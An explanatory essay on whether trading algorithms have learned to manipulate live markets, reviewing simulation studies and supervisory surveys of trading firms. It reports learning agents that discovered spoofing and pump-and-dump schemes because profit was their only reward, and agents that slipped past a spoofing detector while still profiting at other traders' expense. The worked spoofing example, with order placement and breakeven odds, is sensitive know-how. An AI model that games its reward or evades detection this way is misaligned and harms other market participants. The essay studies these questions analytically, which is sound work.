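# Whether trading algorithms have learned to manipulate live markets

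## What would count as learned manipulation in a live market

Market manipulation is conduct that misleads other traders about an asset's supply, demand or price. Computer programs now place many of the orders on stock and futures exchanges, and trading firms train parts of those programs on data instead of having programmers write every rule. A program trained to earn money may learn to do so by manipulating the market, as agents in simulated markets have. The open question is whether this has also happened on a real exchange without anyone intending it.

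Learned manipulation means manipulative trading that a system acquired in training and that no person specified, asked for or knowingly kept. A live market is a real trading venue, where orders can execute against other participants for real money. Discussions of this question tend to conflate the claims that learned manipulation is possible, that it has happened, and that somebody would notice if it had. Simulations provide evidence about whether it is possible, but little about the other two claims. The lack of a known case is evidence only to the extent that somebody could have recognised one, so it helps to define a genuine case before looking for one.

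### A false order in the order book

An order book is the list of unexecuted buy and sell orders at each price on an exchange. The buy orders are called bids, and the sell orders are called offers. A trader can trade immediately against these orders at the going price, or queue an order at a better price and wait. The queued order stays in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it, which is lawful and routine.

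Suppose the best bid for a share is $100.00 and the best offer is $100.02, with 2,000 shares on each side. A trader with 1,000 shares to sell could get $100,000 by selling immediately at the best bid. Instead, the trader posts a buy order for 10,000 shares at $99.99, one cent below the best bid, and hopes that nobody fills it.

The order matters because other traders read the book for hints about the next price. A common summary is the order imbalance:

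(bids − offers) / (bids + offers)

The imbalance runs from −1, when only sellers are waiting, to +1, when only buyers are. It is (2,000 − 2,000) / 4,000, or 0, before the false order arrives, and (12,000 − 2,000) / 14,000, or about 0.71, afterwards, which looks like strong demand. Traders have good reason to watch it. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, studied ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks throughout 2014 and used the imbalance to predict whether the price would next move up or down. Compared with a baseline that ignored the imbalance, their predictions were about 50 to 60 per cent better for stocks priced below $50 and about 10 to 30 per cent better for stocks priced above $100.

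So other algorithms respond. A bid at $100.02 would trade immediately against the 2,000 shares on offer there, so no bid can rest at that price until those shares are gone. Some algorithms buy part of them, and the owners of the rest withdraw their offers, hoping for a higher price. New bids then settle at $100.02. The trader sells 1,000 shares to those bidders for $100,020, which is $20 more than the honest sale would have brought, and cancels the order for 10,000. This is spoofing, which means placing orders one does not want executed, so that others misread supply or demand, and then cancelling them. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) breaks the practice into nearly the same steps, starting with the trader acquiring the shares.

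Placing the false order below the best bid makes it less likely to execute, but also hides it from algorithms that look only at the best prices. Gould and Bonart counted only the orders at the best bid and the best offer, and on that count the imbalance in the example stays at 0. The trick works only on algorithms that look further down the book. Many have reason to do so, because counting more than one price level improves prediction for shares whose minimum price step is small relative to their price, according to *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016). The lower position also protects the spoofer, since a seller would have to go through the 2,000 shares at $100.00 before reaching the false bid. If the false order does execute, the trader is left with 10,000 unwanted shares. If those can be resold for one cent less than they cost, the trader loses $100 and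 also misses the $20 gain, so the scheme is profitable on average as long as the chance of execution is below one in six. In the model in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), spoofing is likewise more likely away from the best price and where the false order has little chance of executing. Earlier work reviewed in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) also found spoofing orders deep in the book.

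### Predicting a price and choosing an order

Whether a program could arrive at this sequence by itself depends on what its training leaves it to decide. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the Dutch financial markets supervisor, the AFM, on fieldwork it did in 2022, distinguishes the program that trades from the model inside it. A trading algorithm decides what to trade and places the orders. An execution algorithm carries out a trade decided elsewhere, usually by splitting a large order into small ones. Either may contain a trained model, and what that model does can vary widely.

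In supervised learning, a firm trains a model to predict something from labelled examples, such as millions of past states of the order book, each paired with the price one second later. Training adjusts the weight of each input until the predictions come close to the recorded prices. A hand-written rule then sends a buy order if the model predicts a rise. The model never picks an order, and posting a false bid would not reduce its prediction error.

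Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The programmer specifies the possible actions and a measure of success, such as profit, but does not know in advance which action the agent will choose in a given market state. In an example from the AFM, a firm that continuously quotes prices to buyers and sellers trains a model to choose the price level for its next order. The model chooses the fifth-best level because buy orders there contributed most to profitable runs in the past.

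An execution algorithm trained in this way could face the same problem as the seller in the example. It can sell at the best bid, post bids of various sizes and prices, cancel them or wait, and its reward is the money from the sale. At first it acts almost at random. In some runs it happens to post a large bid before selling, other algorithms react, and the sale brings in $100,020. Reinforcement learning credits a reward to the earlier actions that led to it as well as to the last one, so the agent assigns a higher value to posting the large bid and does it more often. It also comes to value prompt cancellation, because runs in which the bid stayed in the book sometimes ended with 10,000 unwanted shares. The reward is the same whether the extra $20 comes from the large bid or from patience. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*,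 connect this danger with reward misspecification, in which a numerical objective may leave out part of what its designer wants.

The AFM calls a trading algorithm "implicitly" machine learning based when a model only supplies a number to conventional rules, and "explicitly" so when the model largely determines the action. That distinction matters more than the name of the training method, because a model trained to predict can in practice choose the orders. For example, a firm could use supervised learning to predict the profit from each of fifty possible orders and then send the one with the highest prediction.

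### Four tests for a genuine case

A reported case of learned manipulation in a live market has to pass four tests:

1. Real orders reached a live market.
2. The pattern of trading meets a legal or supervisory definition of manipulation.
3. A learned component chose the orders that made the pattern.
4. No person specified, requested or knowingly kept the behaviour.

The program must have placed real orders, but it could have learned to manipulate elsewhere. For example, an agent that learned spoofing in a simulator and then spoofed on an exchange would qualify. Spoofing only in a firm's test environment would not count, however realistic the environment, because no outside trader could lose money as a result.

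Moving the price is not enough to meet a definition of manipulation, since any large honest order may do that, and a single order is seldom enough evidence either way. Byrd illustrates this with two sequences of the same eight actions. In one, a trader buys at the market price, posts three bids just below the best bid, sells at the market price and cancels the three bids, which looks like spoofing. In the other, the actions are reordered so that the bids and cancellations no longer surround the sale, and the sequence no longer looks suspicious. Regulators therefore look at whole patterns. According to an article in the National Law Review, their criteria include the size of the suspected false orders, the mismatch between them and the genuine ones, and the use of several price levels. Even so, Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*,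 found spoofing hard to define and to detect in order data, and had to construct their own working definition.

Legal definitions also differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Where it does, trading might not qualify if no human intended to manipulate the market, however harmful it was. A practical test is whether a supervisor would treat the pattern as manipulation if a person had entered the same orders by hand. This separates describing the trading from deciding who is to blame for it.

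To count as learned manipulation, the learned component must have chosen the misleading order's side and size, or when to send it. This rules out many programs that use machine learning. If a model forecast the price and a fixed rule posted the large bid, the rule made the pattern. In a mixed case, a model might choose to post the bid while a hand-written timer withdraws it 50 milliseconds later. If training had taught the model to exploit the timer, it would be reasonable to say the model chose the pattern, though an investigator would need the training history to establish that.

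Whether a person specified the behaviour depends heavily on which actions the agent was given, and published experiments differ on this. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gave its agent actions named "manipulative buy" and "manipulative sell", so the agent could learn when spoofing was profitable but did not need to invent it. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) included a large order at the best price that the trader cancels before the next period. That action was not labelled manipulative, but it already combined placing the order with cancelling it. Byrd's agent could buy at once, bid slightly below the market, cancel, sell or wait. An agent that assembles spoofing from these ordinary actions has contributed much more of the scheme itself. A firm whose live system offered a single "post large and withdraw" action would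 have a weak claim that nobody specified the result.

### Three things mistaken for it

Most manipulation that runs on a computer was programmed by a person. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of a futures trader who had commissioned two programs to manipulate the market. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled their large orders after a set time, when somebody filled part of a large order, or when the small genuine orders had filled completely. A round of buying and selling took about two-thirds of a second, too fast for a person to type the orders, but every element of the pattern came from an instruction. Speed and scale are therefore evidence that trading was automated, but not that an algorithm learned to manipulate.

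Manipulation by a person who uses AI tools can also look like learned manipulation. The AFM describes how this could work. Trading firms often feed similar data into their models, so one firm may be able to infer which features of the order book drive its rivals' predictions. If more bids make rival models predict a rise, the firm can add bids to steer those rivals. It might use machine learning to estimate how far they will move, but a person makes the plan. The same is true when somebody deliberately trains an agent to spoof. Byrd cites researchers who trained a spoofing agent to disguise its activity as ordinary quoting so that a detector would miss it. A live version would fail the test of human authorship because the agent learned the disguise but people assigned it to spoof.

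Hand-written code can also produce a misleading pattern by accident. For example, a firm might post a good-faith bid for 10,000 shares at $99.99 while another of its orders offers 1,000 shares at $100.02. To limit the firm's risk, a programmer has added a rule that cancels every open order as soon as any order fills. If a buyer takes the 1,000 shares, the rule cancels the large bid. The order record would look just like the worked example, although nobody planned to mislead and no model learned anything. Industry associations raised a similar concern when the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) was interpreting the American ban on spoofing, defined as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". They objected that without a requirement of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from prohibited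 ones (CFTC 2013). The CFTC declined to add that requirement, but its proposed reading of the ban excluded cancellations made as part of a good-faith attempt to trade.

A trained system could do the same by accident, posting and withdrawing large bids for reasons unrelated to how other traders react. If manipulation is defined only by its effect on other traders, this behavior might pass all four tests. It would still be a weaker example than a case where the profit was shown to come from misleading others, because the training would then explain why the pattern arose and lasted.

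### When staff choose a model by its profit

The hardest case to classify involves no reinforcement learning. A firm's staff build many candidate models, test them all and deploy the most profitable without asking where the profit comes from. Nobody asked for manipulation, but people did choose the model that manipulates, so it is debatable whether they knowingly kept the behaviour.

Selection of this kind is a form of training. A genetic algorithm, a standard technique in machine learning, generates variants of a program, keeps those that score best, alters them and repeats the process. Staff who keep the top performer each month and build the next batch from it are doing the same thing slowly and by hand. They can also find rare behaviour this way. If one candidate in a hundred traded in a spoofing pattern, a batch of 200 independent candidates would contain at least one spoofing model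 about 87 per cent of the time. If spoofing also raised profits more than any legitimate difference between the models, the staff would select a spoofing model whenever a batch contained one.

Replaying recorded market data cannot reward spoofing in the ordinary way, because the traders in the recording have already acted and will not raise their bids in response to a false order. Byrd simulated an entire market so that other traders could react. Choosing a model by its profit can reward spoofing when the trial includes such reactions, as it does in a simulator with responsive traders, a backtest that uses a formula for how orders move prices, or a small trial with real money. If the model spoofed in a real-money trial, the firm would be manipulating a live market before it had finished choosing its model.

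It is easy to believe that the staff did not know the strategy was manipulative. The AFM notes that a firm can add a feature to a model because it improves predictions, without understanding why it does, and that nobody may be able to work out how an algorithm based on machine learning will trade before running it. A team that saw only a table of profits, and had no sign of anything wrong, did not knowingly keep a manipulative strategy. The case should therefore count as learned manipulation if it passes the other tests, even if the team was careless or a court or supervisor holds the firm responsible.

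Whether a model's behaviour counts as learned manipulation can change while the model is running. Suppose that in the sixth week a compliance officer reviews the cancelled bids, recognises the pattern and reports it, but the head of the desk leaves the model on because it makes money. From then on a person has knowingly kept the behaviour, so it is ordinary manipulation, even though it began with the model. The first five weeks still count as learned manipulation. A manager who sees an odd cancellation rate and decides not to look further falls between these two situations. That manager's model passes the fourth test as worded, since suspicion falls short of knowledge, but the case would be poor evidence that the machine had acted alone. To tell these situations apart, an investigator would need to know what the staff saw and when, which the orders do not show.

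## What simulation experiments show, and what they leave open

In several published experiments, agents in simulated markets ended up manipulating prices. Only the experiments that limited the agent to ordinary orders can show that a machine can arrive at manipulation without a person specifying it.

### An agent that assembled spoofing from ordinary orders

The clearest demonstration is Byrd's 2022 simulation of a stock market with 1,010 background traders, all of which followed fixed rules. Of these, 500 placed orders at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and another 500 bought or sold when the price moved away from such an estimate. The last ten used the order book to predict short-term price moves, so a false order could directly mislead only them.

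Byrd first ran a hand-written spoofer to check that spoofing was profitable in this market, and used its orders to train a detector. The detector is a neural network that takes twenty consecutive actions by one trader and returns a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means spoofing. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with an agent that used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation. The agent's inputs were yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had unfilled orders. Its reward was the gain or loss each time it sold its shares, less a small charge for every message to the exchange. Training lasted ten simulated market days, and the results come from the next ten, over ten separate runs.

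| Trader | Mean daily profit | Mean daily result of order-book readers | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | $517 | −$1,654 | 0.000 |
| Learning agent without waiting orders or cancellations | $405 | −$1,776 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing rules | $48,627 | −$158,853 | 0.842 |
| Learning agent with all actions | $61,764 | −$756,587 | 0.755 |
| Learning agent with reduced reward for spoofing | $19,987 | −$86,130 | 0.072 |
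| Learning agent steered away from spoofing actions | $21,871 | −$83,964 | 0.043 |

With every action available, the agent earned about 150 times as much as the version without waiting orders, mostly at the expense of the traders who read the order book. The table shows its profit with waiting orders of 2,500 shares, but its detector score is an average over several order sizes. The agent earned the most with orders of 1,500 shares, about $121,000 a day, compared with $88,985 for the first hand-written spoofer. On rare days it lost very large sums, which Byrd thinks probably happened because another trader had filled a false bid.

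Nobody had defined spoofing as an action or rewarded it, so this is evidence that the agent discovered it. But the design made the discovery easier. A single action cancelled the agent's open orders and posted a new bid near the current price, which makes it easy to keep a false bid close to the market. The agent's messages also reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, more than 600 times faster than those of the quickest trader that read the order book. The comparison with the restricted agent does not prove that the ability to cancel is decisive, because that agent also could not post a waiting bid.

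The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Byrd used the detector to discourage these agents from spoofing, and their scores fell almost to zero. But they still earned about forty times as much as the honest traders, and the order-book readers still lost around $85,000 a day instead of less than $2,000. The agents may have found a legitimate use for waiting orders, or a form of manipulation that the detector missed because it had learned only from variations on one hand-written strategy. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can suppress only behaviour the detector recognises.

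### Markets in which spoofing is the best policy

One agent's behaviour in one simulator could result from how the simulator was built. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas instead worked out mathematically when spoofing is the best available policy, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a 2023 version of their 2024 paper. Under those conditions, any algorithm that finds the best policy will spoof.

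The trader is a market maker, which continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. It tries to maximize expected wealth minus a penalty for holding a large position. Its policy depends on the size of that position and on whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. An imbalance of one-third in either direction separates neutral from the other two states.

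Spoofing helps such a trader because the state of the book affects how soon its own orders fill. In April 2023, orders for the immediate purchase of Apple shares arrived on Nasdaq about 0.18 times a second when the book was neutral and 0.53 times a second when it was buy-heavy. The orders in a buy-heavy book were smaller on average, but total buying still rose from about 20 to about 33 shares a second. A market maker with shares to sell therefore gains if it can make the book buy-heavy with a large bid. For each of six large Nasdaq stocks, Cartea and colleagues found a range of penalties on large positions within which the best policy included spoofing. A market maker more tolerant of large positions spoofs more often. A narrower spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, makes spoofing less attractive, and with no spread it is never worthwhile.

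This result describes the best policy, which an actual learner may never reach. The trading rates also come from a market in which the book tilted for many reasons, including real demand. Other traders might respond less to a false bid than to the information that usually accompanies a buy-heavy book. Cartea and colleagues allowed for large orders that sometimes fail to tilt the book, and their conditions still held if the order meaningfully raised the chance of a tilt. That does not establish whether traders would respond to a false tilt as they do to a real one.

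García Arenas (2025), in the thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, extended the model to a finite trading period, a trend in the asset's value, more than one price level and more than one filled order. Manipulation could still arise in every case. García Arenas calls all such manipulation "quote-based manipulation" and reserves "spoofing" for cases in which the market maker prefers that the large order not be filled. In other cases, the market maker would welcome a fill because it expects to resell the shares quickly while the order book is still tilted. The 2023 version counted some of these cases as spoofing too.

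### Experiments that supplied the false order

Other studies provide less evidence about discovery than their titles suggest. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave their agent ready-made manipulative actions. They represented the market as a grid with eight positions and calculated the best action in each from complete knowledge of the rules. When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most positions. It was no longer among them when the cost of a manipulative action was raised to as much as 4.53, in a model where reaching the goal was worth 1. This 2015 result concerns incentives, since it shows that spoofing is worthwhile when it is effective and costs little.

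*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic market with an order book. Each time the spoofer acted, it posted a bid for 200 units just below the best bid and an offer to sell one unit. A modern reinforcement learning method chose only the price of the small offer. The study is useful for judging where spoofing is profitable, but the spoofer was programmed to place the false bid and did not learn to do so.

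*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, nevertheless concludes from this literature that spoofing by agents "arises often". Among the studies it describes, only Byrd's has an agent that discovered spoofing while trying only to maximise profit. Another study trained a spoofing agent to pass as a market maker, and the rest examined the effects of spoofing or the influence of liquidity. These studies support the claim that agents can learn to spoof, but they don't show how often this would happen.

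### Other ways to move a price

False orders are only one way to manipulate a market. Another is the pump-and-dump, in which a trader buys to push the price up and then sells to people who buy as it rises. *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) used a genetic algorithm to develop trading strategies in an artificial market. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump by interacting with simulated traders who follow trends. These traders buy after the price rises, so whoever started the rise can sell to them at a higher price.

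A trader can also profit by shifting a benchmark, a published rate or index that other contracts use as their price. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman studied this in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023). Gu and colleagues write that the study illustrated how deep reinforcement learning agents can find manipulative practices when profit is their only goal. Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman discuss a benchmark-manipulating agent in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*.

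The market that Tsaknaki and colleagues built in 2026 is a formula for how the price responds to the agent's trades, with no order book or other traders. The agent starts with no shares, trades 21 times and must finish with none. The lasting effect of a trade on the price grows with its size raised to the power 0.1, so a purchase one-tenth as large still has 79 per cent of the effect. Many small purchases can therefore push the price up cheaply before one large sale. After 500 practice rounds, the agent had learned to buy twenty times and then sell everything.

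The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because the reward, as printed in the paper, credits the agent with price times volume when it buys, which encourages buying whether or not it leads to a profit. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first. Its profits in separate test runs are more informative, though they depend on volatility, the size of random price movements. At a moderate volatility, the agent made a statistically significant profit. It also earned more than a method that used the correct formula but had to estimate the numbers in it, even when that method had ten times as much data.

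Tsaknaki and colleagues also tested the agent at a volatility taken from real Microsoft share prices, more than five times the moderate one. The agent's average profit over 1,000 test runs was positive but not statistically significant, and neither was the profit of a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the formula. With that much variation, it would take roughly 6,200 runs for the agent's same average to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

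Several agents can also manipulate a price together. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, summarises a 2025 working paper written with Dou and Ji, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Their simulated agents receive information about an asset's value and trade in a market that includes momentum traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When the asset's value goes up, the agents, without communicating, push the price above that value and then sell as it comes back down, at the momentum traders' expense. The agents use a form of Q-learning that anticipates future events, and they behave differently from simpler agents that only react to past outcomes. If this difference holds more widely, experiments with simple learners may miss schemes that more capable ones would find.

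Researchers have since begun to test language models as traders. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tells each model to maximise its total profit and lets it submit one order per period. There is no order book and nothing to cancel, so the model can collude with another trader but cannot spoof. None of these newer studies repeats Byrd's 2022 simulation, so the evidence that an agent can spoof by combining ordinary orders still rests mainly on that one experiment with a simple learner.

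### What an agent needs in order to learn spoofing

To learn spoofing, an agent must be able to post orders that wait in the book and then cancel them. Its training market must react to those orders, and the learning method must link the later profit to the earlier false order. The gain must also be large enough to detect despite random price movements and the occasional loss when a false order executes.

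Ordinary research on automated trading can come close to meeting these conditions. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) train a market maker to maximise trading revenue while limiting the size of its position. The market maker submits orders of varying sizes at several price levels. In two of the three simulated markets, the other traders respond to imbalances in volume. Cheridito and Weiss use these markets to illustrate the method's performance, but an agent trained there has most of what it needs to learn that a large order changes how other traders act.

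An agent trained on recorded data sees no market reaction to a false order, and it may receive no penalty for one either. If the recorded market would never have filled a large bid, posting and cancelling it does not affect the agent's reward, so training does not discourage this. The agent could then post misleading orders on a live market without having learned that they mislead anyone.

A firm can estimate the missing reaction from the same recordings and add it to the simulation. For example, the neural network in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* predicts price movements on cryptocurrency exchanges from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. The network is meant to detect spoofing, but a trading agent trained against a similar model could earn simulated profits from false orders without interacting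 with another trader.

Those profits might not exist in the real market. Suppose that large bids usually come from buyers with good information. The model will learn that the price rises after a large bid, even if the information caused the rise and the bid had little effect. An agent trained on the model would then learn that a false bid raises the price, when in the real market it would not. The same problem applies to any formula for price impact, including the one Tsaknaki and colleagues used, because the agent exploits the formula whether or not the market behaves that way.

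### Learning with real money

In live trading, the agent can see how other traders really react, but to learn spoofing there, it would have to try placing bids for far more shares than its owner wants.

In the worked example of the false bid for 10,000 shares, the trader gains $20 if nobody fills the bid and loses $100 if somebody does. With a 10 per cent chance of execution, the average gain is $8. If ordinary price movements add a typical variation of $50 to the result of each sale, the agent would need about 240 attempts before its average gain was two standard errors above zero. A fast trading algorithm could make that many attempts in a day.

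That figure is optimistic because it applies to an agent that only has to decide whether one particular scheme works. An agent that must also find the scheme has many more combinations of size, price and timing to try. The learning spoofer built by Gu and colleagues chose only a selling price, yet it trained on 2,500 simulated sessions of about 180 decisions each, or about 450,000 decisions in all.

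Slower schemes are much harder to learn from live trading alone. Tsaknaki and colleagues set their volatility by assuming that a large trade takes 0.39 of a trading day. At that pace, running their agent's 500 practice rounds one after another would take a firm 195 trading days, and 6,200 rounds would take nearly ten years. A firm could shorten this by trading many assets at once, but it would risk more money. An algorithm that learns only from live trading is therefore more likely to pick up a scheme that lasts seconds, such as spoofing, than a pump-and-dump that takes hours.

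### How easily false orders fool simulated traders

Exploring in a simulator costs an agent almost no money, but the agent learns to exploit whatever traders the simulator contains. In the market built by Gu and colleagues, half of the 24 background traders use the order book to decide what to bid. They count an unfilled bid as rejected, so they conclude from a large unfilled bid that low bids fail, and they bid more. The false bid is for 200 units. Background traders order one unit at a time and may never hold more than ten, so none of them could want an order of that size. Those who use the order book respond to it anyway, and their memory covers only the last four transactions.

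Byrd's order-book readers also kept following the same rules, even though they lost an average of more than $750,000 a day against the fully equipped agent with orders of 2,500 shares. A real firm with such losses would probably change its model or switch it off. The simulated profits therefore show what spoofing earns from traders who never adapt.

Real traders can be fooled too, however. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), which Cartea and colleagues cite, found that spoofers on the Korea Exchange made substantial extra profits. The simulations correctly show that false orders can fool people and programs that read the order book. They are less reliable as estimates of how large the profit would be and how long it would last, and both affect whether a learning algorithm would find spoofing and keep doing it.

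Spoofing profits also depend on liquidity, the ease of trading large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Gu and colleagues varied liquidity by changing how densely a market maker placed its orders and how close they were to the asset's estimated value. Spoofing was profitable in all nine of their markets, but much less so in the most liquid ones. The best price for a spoofer with a fixed selling rule to offer was only 10 price steps above the estimated value in the most liquid markets, compared with 140 in the least liquid one. The market maker's offers undercut the spoofer's and also showed other traders that the asset was available at a lower price.

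Speed also matters more to the spoofer in a liquid market. When Gu and colleagues let it update its orders about every 50 time steps instead of every 167, its profit rose by 34.5 per cent in the most liquid market and by 12.6 per cent in the least liquid one. An algorithm therefore seems most likely to learn spoofing in thinly traded assets, because the reward is larger and a slower trader can still earn it. But heavy trading does not rule it out, since the six stocks in which Cartea and colleagues found suitable conditions include Apple and Microsoft.

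### Whether the same algorithm would behave the same way in a live market

Goldstein is much more confident, and regards simulation results as quite credible evidence about real financial markets. Researchers who experiment on people worry about external validity, meaning whether subjects behave the same way in the laboratory as they do outside it. Goldstein argues that this worry is unlikely to arise with AI agents, because "they do not know the difference between the two".

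Goldstein is right that people may act differently because they are being watched or because the stakes are low, and that a Q-learning program will not. But an experiment can also mislead because the laboratory differs from the outside world, and this affects programs at least as much as people. A learning agent's behaviour depends on what its training market rewarded. Goldstein also says that studying an algorithm in isolation is not enough, because it develops in response to an environment made up of other algorithms. If so, changing the other traders can change what the algorithm learns.

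Goldstein's companion study of collusion, with Dou and Ji, illustrates this. Agents using the same learning method reached collusive outcomes when random trading in the market was low and when it was high, but not in between. Applying the manipulation result to a particular exchange would require knowing, among other things, whether enough momentum traders operate there to make the scheme profitable. Records of which firms use which algorithms would help answer this, but Goldstein notes that researchers do not have them.

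Simulations are easy to repeat, as Goldstein also points out. If manipulation appears under every plausible set of market conditions, it matters less that no single simulation is accurate. García Arenas's extensions and the nine markets of Gu and colleagues are steps in this direction. But repetition helps only with the features that researchers vary. If the other traders always follow fixed rules and never learn to ignore false orders, every version of the simulation will share this error.

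Even the narrower point about awareness is less secure for language models than for Q-learning. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, the model's instructions say that the asset takes one of five values with equal probability and that some traders submit random orders. No live market comes with such a description, so the text could reveal that the setting is artificial. That alone doesn't show that a model would trade differently.

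Unrealistic simulated traders are a stronger reason to doubt that learned manipulation would remain profitable in a live market than to doubt that it could occur there. An agent trained against gullible simulated traders would keep its learned behaviour if a firm connected it to an exchange. It could post false orders even if nobody reacted, until further training changed its policy or somebody noticed the losses.

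Further simulations could test part of this. Byrd, like Tsaknaki and colleagues, measured agents in the same kind of market they were trained in. A researcher could train an agent against one group of simulated traders and then run it against another, including traders who adapt after losing money. That would show how much of the manipulation persists in a different market, without placing orders on a real exchange.

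## What trading firms say they run

Agents in simulated markets learned to manipulate because researchers let them choose orders and rewarded them for profit. The same could happen on an exchange only if a trading firm gave a live system similar freedom. Most public evidence on how many firms have done so comes from firms' own answers to supervisors, industry bodies and pollsters. These answers suggest that such systems exist but are uncommon at regulated firms. They do not show how many firms use them, and they cover some of the most likely users poorly or not at all.

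### Price predictors at Dutch high-frequency firms

The most detailed account is the AFM's 2023 study of high-frequency trading, in which firms process signals and place or cancel orders extremely fast. The study is based on fieldwork from 2022. The AFM designed a questionnaire with advice from several trading firms, gave it to a sample of the high-frequency firms it supervises, and discussed the answers with specialists at those firms. The firms trade with their own money, and most act as market makers or practise arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between related assets.

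Between 80 and 100 per cent of the firms' equity and futures algorithms had a machine learning component. In options, the firms relied less on machine learning to price their orders but still used it widely to estimate quantities such as volatility.

Almost all the models used supervised learning to predict a price. They ranged from linear regressions to neural networks and usually had hundreds or even thousands of inputs, including the quantity waiting in the order book, the order imbalance, the recent price trend and volatility. Firms often used many versions of the same measurement, such as the imbalance over the last microsecond, the last ten and the last twenty. They regularly updated the models' weights, so an algorithm's behaviour could change without anyone rewriting its code.

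Hand-written code decided what to do with each prediction. It could send a buy or sell order, or change or cancel an existing one. None of the firms used reinforcement learning in practice.

The AFM also found that a firm's answer can depend on how the question is worded. A firm might say that it does not use machine learning in its trading, because its trading program follows hand-written rules, but say yes when asked whether a trained model supplies any of the numbers in those rules. Any later survey that asks more loosely about "AI" is open to the same misunderstanding.

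### What these systems could have learned

Training a model only to predict recorded prices does not reward it for placing false bids, so the systems the AFM describes had little opportunity to learn spoofing. The firms likewise did not think supervised learning raised the risk of an algorithm learning to manipulate, as long as the model predicts prices and the actions that follow are limited and hard-coded.

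An algorithm that the AFM labels "implicitly" machine learning based may not meet this condition, because it may take the size, price or aggressiveness of an order from a trained model. One of the AFM's examples is a market maker that uses a neural network to determine the price of every order it sends. The firms' models predicted prices, which is reassuring, but that does not mean every implicit algorithm uses its model this way.

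Firms can also tune hand-written rules. A rule that posts a bid needs settings for the number of shares, the distance from the best price and the time before cancellation. If a firm tries fifty combinations in small live trials and keeps the most profitable one, it is selecting behaviour by profit, much as staff do when they choose between candidate models. It could still truthfully describe its machine learning as supervised price prediction. The AFM asked what technique the algorithms used, which is a different question from how the firms arrived at the rules around them.

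The study raises more concern about trading firms as potential victims of manipulation, because the firms the AFM studied relied mainly on the order book to predict prices. The AFM warned that if someone deliberately disturbed the book, the firms' algorithms would automatically take in the distorted data and act on it. A firm might be slow to notice, because a single measurement, such as the imbalance between buy and sell orders, could enter a model in ten different combinations.

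These firms would probably be harder to exploit for long than the simulated traders in Byrd's experiment, who never changed their rules. If false bids became common enough to make the imbalance a poor predictor, the next update should reduce the imbalance's weight. But a spoofer that acted rarely might not trigger that correction.

### Why finding no reinforcement learning in 2022 settles little

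Most of the firms agreed that reinforcement learning might become a promising technique, and some said that firms might soon apply it to this type of algorithm. The AFM expected that firms elsewhere in algorithmic trading were already using it.

Both the AFM and the firms saw a substantial risk that a reinforcement learning system would learn to manipulate if someone applied the technique naively and certain conditions held. A firm that shared this view had a reason to avoid reinforcement learning or restrict it heavily. It would also find it harder to claim later that manipulation by its own agent surprised it.

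The AFM describes its findings as a snapshot that does not represent high-frequency trading in general, and it refers only to "several" firms. A small sample can easily miss a technique that a minority uses. If a quarter of all high-frequency firms used reinforcement learning, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 6 per cent of the time. If one in ten used it, the sample would miss them all about 35 per cent of the time.

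The AFM also studied what was inside the algorithms, not how they behaved with other traders in the market. In its list of risks, it states that it had not encountered an algorithm learning to manipulate. It based this on the kind of models the firms described, not on a search of their orders for manipulative patterns.

### Execution algorithms at banks

The AFM limited its study to algorithms that make the trading decision themselves. That excluded execution algorithms, which include the best-known live uses of reinforcement learning. JPMorgan introduced one called LOXM for share orders in 2017. Royal Bank of Canada followed in 2020 with Aiden, which it developed with its research institute, Borealis AI. Both banks said their systems used reinforcement learning to decide how to carry out a client's order.

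These announcements show that reinforcement learning had reached live trading before the AFM began its fieldwork. They are weaker evidence of what banks run now, since a bank can replace the model without renaming the product, or drop the product without announcing it. Banks also advertise these systems to clients, so they have a reason to emphasise the learning and say less about the fixed rules around it.

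How much an execution algorithm could learn about spoofing depends on which orders it may send. In the worked example, the seller profits from a large false bid. A bank that has to sell a client's shares has little reason to let its algorithm post bids, and without them that scheme is impossible. The algorithm could still post and cancel large sell orders, but these would tend to lower the price it gets for the shares.

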